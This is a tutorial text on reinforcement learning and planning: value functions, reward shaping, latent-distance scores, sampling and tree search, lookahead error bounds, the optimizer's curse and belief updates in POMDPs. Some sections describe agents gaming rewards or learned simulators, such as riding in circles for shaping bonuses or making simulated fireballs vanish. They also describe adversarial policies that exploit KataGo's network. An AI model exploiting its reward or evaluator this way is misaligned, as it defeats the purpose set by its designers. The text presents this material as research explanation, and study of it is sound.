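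The values of a bad policy are still useful for finding a better one. For the coin-tossing robot, driving to the kitchen has an action value of 3.25 and driving to the office 7.25, where lower is better. A robot that always picks the action with the lower value stops tossing the coin. Bellman's policy improvement theorem guarantees that choosing greedily by a policy's exact action values never gives a worse policy. Alternating between evaluating a policy and improving it leads to an optimal one under standard conditions.

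### One function for many goals

An ordinary value function estimates value for only one reward function. If the robot's goal changes from the hall to the office, the robot needs new values for every state. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) added the goal as a second input, so a single network $V(s, g)$ estimates the value of state $s$ for goal $g$.

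In their simplest setting, every goal is a state, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for entering it and 0 otherwise. If every action has a certain outcome and the goal is $d$ actions away, then $V(s,g) = \gamma^{d-1}$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a gripper that never slips, the starting state has a value of 0.81 for the goal "hall, mug in gripper", which is three actions away, and 0.9 for "kitchen, mug in gripper", which is two actions away.

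To train the network, Schaul and colleagues arranged known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal. They gave each row and column a short vector, chosen so that the product of a row's vector and a column's vector approximated the entry where they met. One network then learned to compute the row vectors from the states, and another learned to compute the column vectors from the goals. This was about ten times faster than training on the values directly. Longer vectors kept improving the value estimates after the agent's behavior had stopped improving, presumably because choosing an action only requires ranking the values correctly. In a maze of four rooms, a network trained only on goals in three of them could also guide the agent to goals in the fourth. It helped that states and goals had the same features and that the agent had already encountered states in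 the fourth room.

*Successor features* also reuse what an agent has learned, but for new rewards instead of new goal states. In 1993 Peter Dayan proposed describing a state by how often the agent will visit every other state under a fixed policy. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to general features. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r = \phi \cdot w$. The successor features are the expected discounted sum of those features,

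$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i \phi_{t+i} \,\Big|\, s_t = s,\ a_t = a\Big], \qquad\text{and so}\qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w.$$

The vector $\psi$ describes where the policy will take the agent, and $w$ describes how good it is to be there. An agent can learn $\psi$ by temporal-difference learning because $\psi$ satisfies a Bellman equation with features in place of rewards.

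Suppose the mug robot's three features count its actions in the hall, the kitchen and the office. Fetching the mug takes one action in the hall and 2.25 in the kitchen, so $\psi = (1,\ 2.25,\ 0)$. If every action has reward $-1$, then $w = (-1, -1, -1)$ and the value is $-3.25$. At lunchtime the kitchen is crowded and each action there has reward $-3$, so $w = (-1, -3, -1)$. The robot can compute the same policy's new value, $-1 - 6.75 = -7.75$, without making another trip.

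Suppose the office has a spare mug, and the robot has also learned a policy for fetching that one, with $\psi = (1,\ 0,\ 2.25)$. At lunchtime this policy is still worth $-3.25$, so the robot should go to the office. Barreto and colleagues generalize this choice. In every state, the agent evaluates all its stored policies under the new weights and takes the action with the highest value under any of them. They prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy if the stored policies' action values are exact. If those values are off by up to $\epsilon$, the resulting policy can be worse than the best stored one by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

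The guarantee doesn't make the new policy optimal. If the new reward requires a route that no stored policy takes, the agent may never find it this way. Barreto and colleagues point out that the weighted sum can represent any reward in principle, since the reward could itself be one of the features, but this helps only with rewards someone knew about in advance. The robot's features count actions by room, so no choice of weights can express a penalty that applies only when the robot wakes someone in the office while carrying a mug. If the door between the hall and the kitchen closes permanently, the robot also has to relearn $\psi$.

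### Turning a heuristic into reward

If a robot receives a reward only for finishing, it may wander for a long time before it learns anything. Designers therefore like to add rewards for progress, which is called shaping. Shaping can teach the wrong behavior. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learning program for riding a simulated bicycle toward a goal, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward each time it headed toward the goal.

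Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which bonuses are safe. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns each state a number, its *potential*, and for every move from $s$ to $s'$ add the reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a run from $s_0$ to $s_T$, each potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and they cancel:

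$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the task ends in a state with potential 0, or goes on forever with $\gamma < 1$ and bounded potentials, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

A heuristic is a natural choice of potential, with $\Phi(s) = -h(s)$. Let $h$ be the cost of fetching the mug without slips, which is 3 from the hall, 2 from the kitchen, 4 from the office and 1 once the mug is in the gripper. With $\gamma = 1$, the reward is now $-1 - 2 + 3 = 0$ for driving to the kitchen and $-1 - 4 + 3 = -2$ for driving to the office, so the robot learns after one move that the office was a mistake. A successful grasp and the drive back each earn 0, and a slip earns $-1$. The best policy now earns $-0.25$ on average, which is its original $-3.25$ plus the constant 3.

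By contrast, a bonus of 3 every time the robot enters the kitchen would let it gain 1 per lap forever, because driving to the kitchen and back to the hall reduces its reward by only 2. The robot would then have no reason to pick up the mug. A potential that is higher by 3 in the kitchen would subtract the 3 again when the robot left. Ng and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, only bonuses based on potentials are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Any other bonus changes the best policy in some environment, though it may be harmless in others.

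Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as one without it whose action values start at the potential. The heuristic therefore serves as a first guess that experience corrects. If a planner looks ahead only $T$ steps, however, the term $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ remains and varies from plan to plan, so adding the shaping reward amounts to scoring the last predicted state with the heuristic.

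### Distance in latent space as a score

Agents that plan with joint-embedding models often use neither rewards nor values. The user supplies an image of the goal, the encoder turns it into a latent state $z_g$, and the planner prefers the action sequence whose predicted final state is nearest to $z_g$. *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) lists LeWorldModel and DINO-WM as measuring this with Euclidean distance, and V-JEPA 2-AC with the sum of absolute differences. Kim argues that a latent space is ready for planning only if distances in it approximate quantities such as the remaining cost, which training to predict the next embedding doesn't ensure.

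The problem remains even if the encoder reproduces the floor plan perfectly. Suppose the robot is at $(4, 0)$ and the goal is at $(6, 0)$, with a wall between them along $x = 5$. The only door is at $y = 8$, and each move covers one unit. The goal is 2 units away in a straight line, but the route takes 18 moves: 8 up, 2 across and 8 down. After five moves toward the door, the straight-line distance has grown from 2 to 5.4, and the robot doesn't get closer to the goal than it was at the start until the seventeenth move. A planner with a shorter horizon scores staying put above moving toward the door.

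A* would still find the route using straight-line distance. That distance never overestimates the number of moves, and A* keeps the states it has passed over, so it can return to them. A planner that only compares the end states of a few hundred sampled sequences doesn't keep passed-over states, so it can't go back to them.

Real encoders are worse than this perfect one. LeWorldModel's developers suspected that its poor results on the Two-Room task came from the term that spreads out the embeddings. In *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, You, Tao and colleagues (2026) placed the dot at every position and measured the latent distance to the goal. Within 12 pixels of the goal, this distance ranked positions almost correctly (a rank correlation of 0.91). Over the whole map, the correlation was $-0.17$, and some regions far from the goal had a low latent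 distance to it. In every failed episode, the dot got stuck in one region.

The latent states do contain the dot's position. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) recovered it from the embeddings of a retrained LeWorldModel with a linear formula, to within 2 units on average. But latent distance stopped rising once the dot was about 80 units from the goal and fell beyond about 120, so the planner could reduce the distance it was minimizing by moving the dot farther away. The developers' explanation may still be partly right, since the spreading term could cause this distortion. Singh's four models differed in too many ways to tell.

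### Repairing the distance

One family of repairs trains the encoder differently. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, penalize turns in the path that a recording traces through latent space. With $v_t = z_{t+1} - z_t$, the extra loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{curv}} = 1 - \frac{v_t \cdot v_{t+1}}{\lVert v_t \rVert\,\lVert v_{t+1} \rVert}.$$

If the path through a doorway becomes a straight line, the distance between its ends reflects its length. Wang and colleagues also built a maze in which touching the right wall moves the agent to the left side. In an example they show, the planner used this shortcut even though the two sides look far apart in the image.

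In *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*, Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026) train the encoder so that the negative distance $-\lVert E(s) - E(g) \rVert$ is itself a goal-conditioned value function, using a Bellman target with a reward of $-1$ per step. They expect its estimates to be worst far from the goal, because training rarely includes states and goals that far apart and discounting makes the values there nearly equal. With $\gamma = 0.95$, one step toward a goal 100 steps away changes the value by only 0.006.

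An ordinary distance is also the same in both directions, but *Progress-JEPA* (2026) notes that the difficulty of reaching a goal generally isn't. The mug robot can get from "mug on counter" to "mug in gripper" with a grasp or two, but it cannot return because it cannot put the mug down. Destrade and colleagues therefore also tried a *quasi-distance*, which may differ by direction. It did better even in environments where every move is reversible. They attribute this to the network's greater flexibility.

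A second family of methods changes the score but not the world model. A method by You and colleagues connects each embedding from the training data to its nearest neighbors and measures the shortest path through this network to the goal. Li, Wang and colleagues (*World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics*, 2026) and Singh each train a small network to predict how many steps separate two frames of a recording. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, 2026) begin with starting points near the goal, where plain distance works. They train an adapter to give later frames of a successful run a lower cost than earlier ones, then move the starting points farther out.

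| Work | Task | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | U-shaped maze | 81% | 100% |
| Destrade and colleagues (quasi-distance) | wall with a door, small steps | 55% | 71% |
| You and colleagues | Two-Room, goals 75 steps away | 27% | 95% |
| Li and colleagues | Two-Room, distant goals | 7% | 97% |
| Singh | Two-Room, goals 100 steps away | 26% | 98% |
| Mylonas and Spyropoulos | two rooms with a doorway | 54% | 98% |

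The rows use different models and goals, so they can't be used to rank the methods. But within each row of the second family, the world model stays the same, which is good evidence that the poor results came from the score. You et al. also replaced the learned predictor with the simulator, and plain distance still did worse than their graph. Li et al. found that a network trained on shuffled step counts never succeeded, so adding a network isn't enough alone.

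All of these are small simulated tasks, and in most of them the only difficulty is getting around an obstacle. The gains are smaller when a robot has to push a block: the method of You and colleagues gained 15 percentage points on the most distant goals there. The learned scores also depend on the recordings. When the recordings had too few trips through the doorway, the success rate of Li and colleagues' method fell to zero, and balanced coverage restored it to 100 percent. A step count from a recording also reflects the policy that made it, so if the person steering the robot took longer than necessary, two nearby states will look far apart.

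Singh found a further weakness by applying the same repair to the weights that LeWorldModel's developers released. The released predictor was less accurate, and the planner reached only 34 percent of the distant goals using the learned step count, even after the step count was trained on predicted as well as real states. It reached 70 percent using the plain distance between positions, which a linear formula read from the embeddings, although this distance ignores the wall. The planner scores predicted states, and a flexible learned score becomes less reliable as those states differ more from real ones.

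## Searching over futures, and why the best-scoring one disappoints

A planner that has a world model and a value function can combine them in one score. It runs the model for $H$ steps, adds up the predicted rewards, and adds the estimated value of the last predicted state:

$$\hat G = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, \hat r_t + \gamma^H\, \hat V(\hat s_H).$$

Suppose the mug robot's gripper slips one time in five and two of its learned cost estimates are wrong. It estimates 4 for the kitchen, where the true cost is 2.25, and 3 for the office, where the true cost is 4.25. Its estimates for the hall (3.25) and for holding the mug in the kitchen (1) are correct. Looking one step ahead, the robot scores the kitchen at $1 + 4 = 5$ and the office at $1 + 3 = 4$, so it drives to the office. Looking two steps ahead, it scores "kitchen, then grasp" at $2 + 0.8 \cdot 1 + 0.2 \cdot 4 = 3.6$ and "office,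 then hall" at $2 + 3.25 = 5.25$, so it drives to the kitchen. The second step helps because it replaces each room's wrong estimate with a prediction of what the next action does and a mostly better estimate of the cost after that action.

This robot can try every sequence because it has so few actions. A chess program has too many sequences to try, and a robot arm can set each motor to any value within a range, so their planners have to choose which sequences to examine.

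### Sampling whole plans

For continuous actions, model-predictive control usually works by trial and error inside the model. The *cross-entropy method* is one of the simplest versions:

1. Draw several hundred action sequences of length $H$ from a bell curve, which has its own mean and spread for each motor at each step.
2. Run every sequence through the world model and compute its score $\hat G$.
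3. Keep the best-scoring sequences, which researchers call the elites.
4. Set the mean and spread to those of the elites, and go back to step 1.
5. After a few rounds, execute the first action, observe, and plan again. The new search starts from the old plan shifted by one step.

*Model predictive path integral* control, or MPPI, changes step 4 so that better elites count for more. *Model Predictive Control with Self-supervised Representation Learning* (2023) describes a form in which a sequence's weight depends on how far its score $G_i$ falls below the best score $G^*$. The weight is usually $e^{\tau(G_i - G^*)}$, where $\tau$ is a constant. Suppose the mug robot is deciding how far to extend its arm, and the three best samples are 20, 24 and 30 cm, with scores of −3, −2 and −4. The cross-entropy method moves the mean to 24.7 cm. With $\tau = 0.5$, the weights are 0.61, 1 and 0.37, and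 MPPI moves the mean to 23.9 cm, which is closer to the best sample.

The agent in *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) plans using MPPI and a learned model that predicts latent states, rewards and values without reconstructing images. It looks three steps ahead and uses the value function to estimate the reward after that. In each round it scores 512 action sequences, 24 of them from a learned policy, and keeps the best 64. Six rounds require about 9,200 one-step predictions for every action the agent takes. With the same settings for every task, TD-MPC2 outperformed its predecessor and the other methods its developers tested, including DreamerV3, across 104 simulated control tasks.

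The method averages actions, so it doesn't work directly with discrete ones such as chess moves, where "move the bishop" and "castle" have no average. Hansen and colleagues call the extension to discrete actions an open problem and suggest that tree search could be used there instead.

### Growing a tree

*Monte Carlo tree search* builds a tree of predicted states and mostly explores the branches that look best. AlphaZero and its successor MuZero both use it. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* describes MuZero's version, which runs repeated simulations of three stages each.

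1. **Selection.** Start from the present state and follow the tree downward, choosing an action at each state by the formula below, until the path leaves the tree.
2. **Expansion.** Use the model once to predict the reward and the next state, and add that state to the tree. The network supplies a value for the new state and a probability for each action from it.
3. **Backup.** Go back up the path and update the average value of every action on it, using the predicted rewards and the new value.

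The selection formula picks the action with the largest

$$Q(s,a) + P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}\left(c_1 + \ln\frac{\sum_b N(s,b) + c_2 + 1}{c_2}\right).$$

$Q$ is the action's average value so far, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. $P$ is the probability the policy network gave the action, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The second term is a bonus for actions with a high $P$ that the search has rarely tried. With $c_1 = 1.25$ and $c_2 = 19{,}652$, the bracket grows only from 1.25 to about 1.29 over 800 simulations.

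Suppose the mug robot is in the hall, and its policy network wrongly assigns a probability of 0.7 to the office and 0.3 to the kitchen. After ten simulations, the search has tried the office seven times, with an average value of 0.5, and the kitchen three times, with an average of 0.8. The office scores $0.5 + 0.7 \cdot \frac{3.16}{8} \cdot 1.25 = 0.85$ and the kitchen scores $0.8 + 0.3 \cdot \frac{3.16}{4} \cdot 1.25 = 1.10$. The next simulation therefore goes to the kitchen, and the network's probabilities matter less with every visit.

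When the search ends, the agent chooses among the actions at the root according to how often the search visited each one. An action that got one high estimate attracts more visits, and these usually lower its average if the estimate was too high. MuZero uses the list of legal moves only at the root and relies on its learned model everywhere else in the tree. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games.

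### What lookahead buys

Let the value function be wrong by at most $\epsilon$ in any state. An agent that looks one step ahead and takes the best-scoring action can lose up to $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ compared with the best policy, because it may pay for the error again at every step. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) gives the corresponding bound for $H$ steps with an exact model:

$$\frac{2\gamma^H \epsilon}{1-\gamma^H}.$$

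The factor $\gamma^H$ appears because the score discounts the value estimate $H$ times. The paper applies the bound to an agent that replans after every action, but it actually holds for one that carries out all $H$ planned actions before replanning. An agent that replans after every action can be misled again at each step. Looking $H$ steps ahead is the same as looking one step ahead with a value function whose error is at most $\gamma^{H-1}\epsilon$, so for this agent the one-step result gives a bound of $2\gamma^H\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ instead.

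With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the largest possible return is 10, and the most that each agent can lose is:

| Steps ahead | Carries out the whole plan | Replans after every action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

The values in both columns shrink with depth, and they describe the worst arrangement of errors. The table leaves out an advantage of replanning when the model is inexact, because replanning brings in new observations.

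The value function helps the search in return. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* describes a simulated humanoid that has to stand up from the floor. With a short horizon and no value function, the planner quickly found a way to sit up but never found the longer sequence of movements needed to stand. The same horizon was enough once the planner had a value function learned from experience.

### Why deeper is sometimes worse

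With an inexact model, every further step brings in a new error. Looking one step further replaces the value error $\epsilon$ with the model's error at that step, $\delta$, plus a discounted value error $\gamma\epsilon$. In the worst case this is an improvement only if

$$\delta < (1-\gamma)\,\epsilon.$$

In the example above, the limit is 0.05. If the model is equally accurate at every step, the planner should look ahead either as far as it can or as little as it can. But learned models tend to get worse along a rollout because errors compound. If the errors at the first four steps are 0.015, 0.030, 0.045 and 0.060, the best depth is three, because the fourth error exceeds the limit.

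Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots (2020), in *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound with the same trade-off, in which the model-error term grows with $H$ and the value-error term shrinks. For the numbers above, their bound is lowest at 12 steps if the model's costs and transition probabilities are off by up to 0.01, and at 6 steps if they are off by up to 0.05. These depths are a rough guide at best, because the model-error term grows without limit and so the formula always gives a best depth, even for a model that is equally accurate at every step. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, add a third source of loss, the good plans that the search misses.

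Planning further ahead may stop helping. In an experiment in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), planning five steps ahead clearly beat planning one step ahead, but nine steps ended up no better than five. *HaM-World* (2026) describes one way long rollouts can fail in learned latent states. If each prediction moves different states slightly closer together, repeated prediction can merge them, and the planner can no longer distinguish its options. The first TD-MPC agent, introduced in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022), starts training with a one-step horizon and lengthens it as its model improves.

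MuZero gained more from longer searches in Go than in Atari games. In Go, its play kept improving with searches of up to 10 seconds per move, although it had trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds. In Atari games, the benefit leveled off at around 100 simulations and then declined slightly. Its developers suspect the learned model is less accurate for Atari games.

Deeper search can make choices worse even when the model is perfect. Dana Nau (1983), in *Decision Quality as a Function of Search Depth on Game Trees*, proved that for an infinite class of games, looking further ahead makes the program's decisions more and more random. Researchers call this *search pathology*. A small calculation shows how it can happen. Take a game with two moves in every position, where a player wins if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position. Let 61.8 percent of positions be wins for the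 player to move, a share that stays the same from level to level, and let the positions be independent of each other. An evaluation function labels each position as won or lost and is wrong 10 percent of the time. If the program searches to a given depth, labels the positions there and works back to the root, its verdict on the root is wrong this often:

| Depth | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
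| Wrong verdicts | 10.0% | 11.7% | 14.1% | 16.0% | 19.3% |

The program recognizes a lost position only if it labels both of the position's successors correctly. Taking the best or worst of several noisy labels amplifies errors instead of averaging them out.

Chess programs nevertheless play better when they search deeper. Nau and others attributed the difference largely to the assumption of independence. In chess, positions one move apart usually have similar prospects, so an evaluation error is less likely to change the result of the search. Evaluations also tend to be more reliable near the end of a game.

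### How far a network gets without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network to choose chess moves without searching. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, evaluate every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each. A transformer with 270 million parameters learned to predict these evaluations from 15.3 billion examples, and it plays the move with the highest prediction. In fast games on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs.

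Almost every game soon reaches positions that were never in the training data, so the network can't have memorized its moves. The search took place beforehand, when Stockfish spent the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing on the evaluations. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between programs, which allows a comparison of the same networks with and without search:

| Program | Tournament rating without search | With search |
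|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| The 270-million-parameter transformer | 2299 | not tested |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | not tested | 2711 |

The figures without search are for each program's value network, which was stronger than its policy network. With search, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero (an open-source program of the same type) used 400 simulations per move. Search added well over 400 rating points to both. By the usual rating formula, a player with that advantage scores more than 90 percent. The transformer also remained about 400 points behind the engine that supplied its training data.

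Other developers have also built strong chess transformers. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes networks built to play well rather than to imitate an engine. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines BT4, a Leela network that plays at grandmaster level using only its policy. The paper's test against a person was small, with five wins against one player rated above 2100. BT4 also learned from games in which the program used tree search, so much of its knowledge again came from search. The strongest programs still search when they play. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives engine ratings from April 2026 of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela with search, on a scale that isn't comparable with Lichess ratings.

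### The optimizer's curse

A planner that compares many noisy scores and picks the highest will usually be disappointed, even if the scores are right on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on decision analysis. Suppose all plans have the same true worth, and each estimate is off by an independent random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. No plan is overrated on average, but the winner is, because a plan wins by having a large positive error:

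| Plans compared | Average overrating of the winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

Comparing more plans increases the disappointment, but each additional plan adds less. Similar plans have similar errors, so 512 sampled sequences behave like a smaller number of independent ones. But the cross-entropy method and MPPI generate new candidates near the previous best-scoring ones, so they keep moving toward plans whose errors raise the score.

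If every estimate is equally noisy, the highest-scoring plan is still a sensible choice, but the planner expects too much of it. This matters when the planner compares that plan with an outside option, such as a colleague's offer to fetch the mug. The problem is more serious when some estimates are much noisier than others, because the planner can then choose the wrong plan. Suppose one familiar plan is known to be worth exactly 1, and ten unfamiliar plans are worth 0 but have estimation errors with standard deviation 1. At least one of the ten will score above 1 about 82 percent of the time, and the planner will then choose a worthless plan. With a hundred unfamiliar plans, this is practically certain.

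Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as evidence and combine it with what one would have expected beforehand. If the true values of unfamiliar plans vary around 0 with standard deviation 0.5, the planner should multiply their scores by

$$\frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2 + 1^2} = 0.2.$$

The highest of a hundred scores then typically drops from about 2.8 to about 0.56, and the planner correctly prefers the familiar plan. The correction depends on accurate prior expectations and an accurate estimate of the noise, and a designer rarely has either for a learned model in unfamiliar states.

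### High scores in the model, low scores in the world

Zidan and colleagues credit David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with reviving world models by training agents entirely inside a learned simulation. That work, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), also contains one of the clearest examples of a policy that exploits a simulation's errors. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the policy inside a learned model of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs and the score is the number of time steps survived. In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from ever firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed, tricks that do not exist in the real game.

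Ha and Schmidhuber then varied a "temperature" that controls how random the model's predictions are:

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent survived almost as long as an episode could last inside the model, but in the real game it did no better than an agent that moved at random, which scored 210. Raising the temperature made the model's predictions more random, so its errors were harder to exploit and the agent had to learn to dodge. Too much randomness made the simulated game too hard to learn from. The agent acted from a trained policy without planning, which shows that training a policy in a model carries the same risk of exploiting the model's errors as searching over plans.

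Better average accuracy doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of LeWorldModel on the task of moving a dot between two rooms. The version with the lowest one-step prediction error performed worst on distant goals. The paper suggests that a more accurate model may produce sharper differences in score, leading the planner to commit to extreme actions that a score based only on the final state doesn't penalize until the end of the horizon. The three versions also differed in how many past frames they used, so this explanation is unproven.

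In a game, an opponent can deliberately look for the errors. KataGo is an open-source Go program that combines tree search with a neural network and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. The adversary won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs can beat the adversary. It wins by steering the game into a kind of position that KataGo's network misjudges. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help.

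More search made the attack less successful but didn't stop it. KataGo had a perfect model of the game because it used the exact rules of Go, so the errors had to come from its network. The search uses the same network to evaluate every position, so an error shared by a class of positions doesn't average out.

The defenses researchers have tried are only partly effective. Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested three in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024): training on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different type of network. Some stopped known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with variations on the original weakness.

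### Remedies and their costs

One common precaution is to train several models or value functions and distrust plans on which they disagree. For plans made from a fixed set of recordings, Sikchi and colleagues use the score

$$\text{mean}(\hat G) - \beta\,\text{std}(\hat G),$$

where the mean and standard deviation are over the models in the ensemble, and $\beta$ controls the caution. Suppose three models give the mug robot's usual route scores of −3.0, −3.1 and −3.2, and give an untried shortcut −1, −2 and −6. The shortcut has the better mean, −3.0 against −3.1. With $\beta = 0.5$ it falls to about −4.1, and the usual route stays near −3.1.

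An ensemble multiplies the computation needed for training and prediction. Disagreement also can't reveal a mistake that all the members share, which is likely if the recordings never showed the relevant situation. The right $\beta$ depends on the scale of the values, so Hansen and colleagues adjust the penalty's strength automatically when they penalize disagreement among TD-MPC2's five value functions in a similar setting. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) penalizes disagreement only in the value of the last predicted state.

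Caution also keeps an agent from learning. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* gives a bonus, rather than a penalty, to states on which its value functions disagree, so that the agent explores them. In a maze without rewards, the agent explored every corridor. A designer may therefore want a bonus while the robot practices and a penalty once a mistake would have serious consequences.

Another approach keeps the plan close to a policy the agent already knows. Sikchi and colleagues start the search from the actions of a learned policy and limit how far it can move from them. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) adds a constraint to the TD-MPC family because the planner collects the data but the value function evaluates the learned policy, and the value function becomes unreliable when the planner and policy behave differently. With these limits, the planner may miss a much better plan that is far from what the policy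 would do.

Short rollouts limit the damage from model errors but make the agent rely more on its value function. Bhardwaj and colleagues soften this choice by averaging the scores for all horizons up to $H$:

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\lambda^i\, Q_i + \lambda^H Q_H.$$

$Q_i$ is the score with $i$ predicted steps followed by the value estimate. At $\lambda = 0$ the agent uses only its value function, and at $\lambda = 1$ only the full rollout. $\lambda$ is lowered during training because the value function improves with experience while the hand-made simulators stay wrong. In simulated manipulation tasks with badly biased models, this approach performed about as well as planning with the true dynamics, though it adds another setting to tune.

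Frequent replanning can correct errors that the next observation reveals, such as a failed grasp, but a planner that keeps using the same wrong model will repeat its mistakes. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a robot that pushes an object using a model in which objects never keep rolling or sliding after a push. The robot overcorrects at every step and eventually pushes the object off the table.

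Replanning also takes time, during which the world keeps changing. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a target can be out of date before the robot reaches it. To avoid waiting, the robot can carry out its current actions while computing the next ones, but then the designer has to decide when a new observation should interrupt the current plan.

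## When the state is hidden: beliefs, memory and the worth of looking

So far the robot has always known where the mug is. Suppose now that the doors to the kitchen and the office are closed but unlocked, so the robot sees a room only after driving into it. Based on earlier mornings, it estimates a 70 percent chance that the mug is in the kitchen and a 30 percent chance that it is in the office. Both cases look the same from the hall, which makes this a problem of partial observability. To keep the numbers simple, we assume the gripper never slips.

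If the robot tries the right room first, its total cost is 3, as before. If it tries the wrong one first, the wasted trip adds 2, for a total of 5. The expected cost is therefore $0.7 \cdot 3 + 0.3 \cdot 5 = 3.6$ if it tries the kitchen first and 4.4 if it tries the office first. The robot can also check a blurry camera that covers both rooms, at a cost of 0.35. The camera identifies the right room 90 percent of the time. To decide whether to use it, the robot has to predict how the camera's reading would change its beliefs.

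### From observations to a belief

A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, extends an MDP with a set of possible observations and an observation function $O(o \mid s', a)$, the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The agent keeps a belief state $b$, in which $b(s)$ is the probability of state $s$ given everything it has done and observed.

After each action and observation, the agent updates the belief in two steps. It first uses the transition probabilities to predict where the action has led:

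$$\bar b(s') = \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s).$$

It then applies Bayes' rule, which multiplies each state's predicted probability by the chance that this state would produce the observation, and divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\,\bar b(s')}{\Pr(o \mid b, a)}, \qquad \Pr(o \mid b, a) = \sum_{s'} O(o \mid s', a)\,\bar b(s').$$

Consulting the camera doesn't move anything, so the prediction step leaves the belief at 70 and 30 percent. The second step gives:

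| Camera names | Chance of this with mug in kitchen | Chance of this with mug in office | Total | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kitchen | 0.7 · 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.3 · 0.1 = 0.03 | 0.66 | 95% kitchen |
| office | 0.7 · 0.1 = 0.07 | 0.3 · 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.34 | 79% office |

The robot is less sure after "office" than after "kitchen", because "office" contradicts what it believed before.

An agent also learns from failing to see something. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a corridor of four squares in which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. The agent starts in one of those three with equal probability. It tries to move east, which works 90 percent of the time and otherwise takes it west, and it doesn't see the goal. The probability that it is in the first square falls from 33 to 10 percent,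 while the probabilities for the second and fourth rise to 45 percent each. If it tries to move east again and still doesn't see the goal, the probability that it is in the fourth square rises to 74 percent.

### Why scores attach to beliefs

A belief leaves out the order of events and most of their detail, but it keeps all the information that matters for choosing actions. In the formulas above, the chance of the next observation depends only on the current belief and the action, and the next belief depends only on the current belief, the action and the observation. So if two histories lead to the same belief, every later plan has the same expected result after either one.

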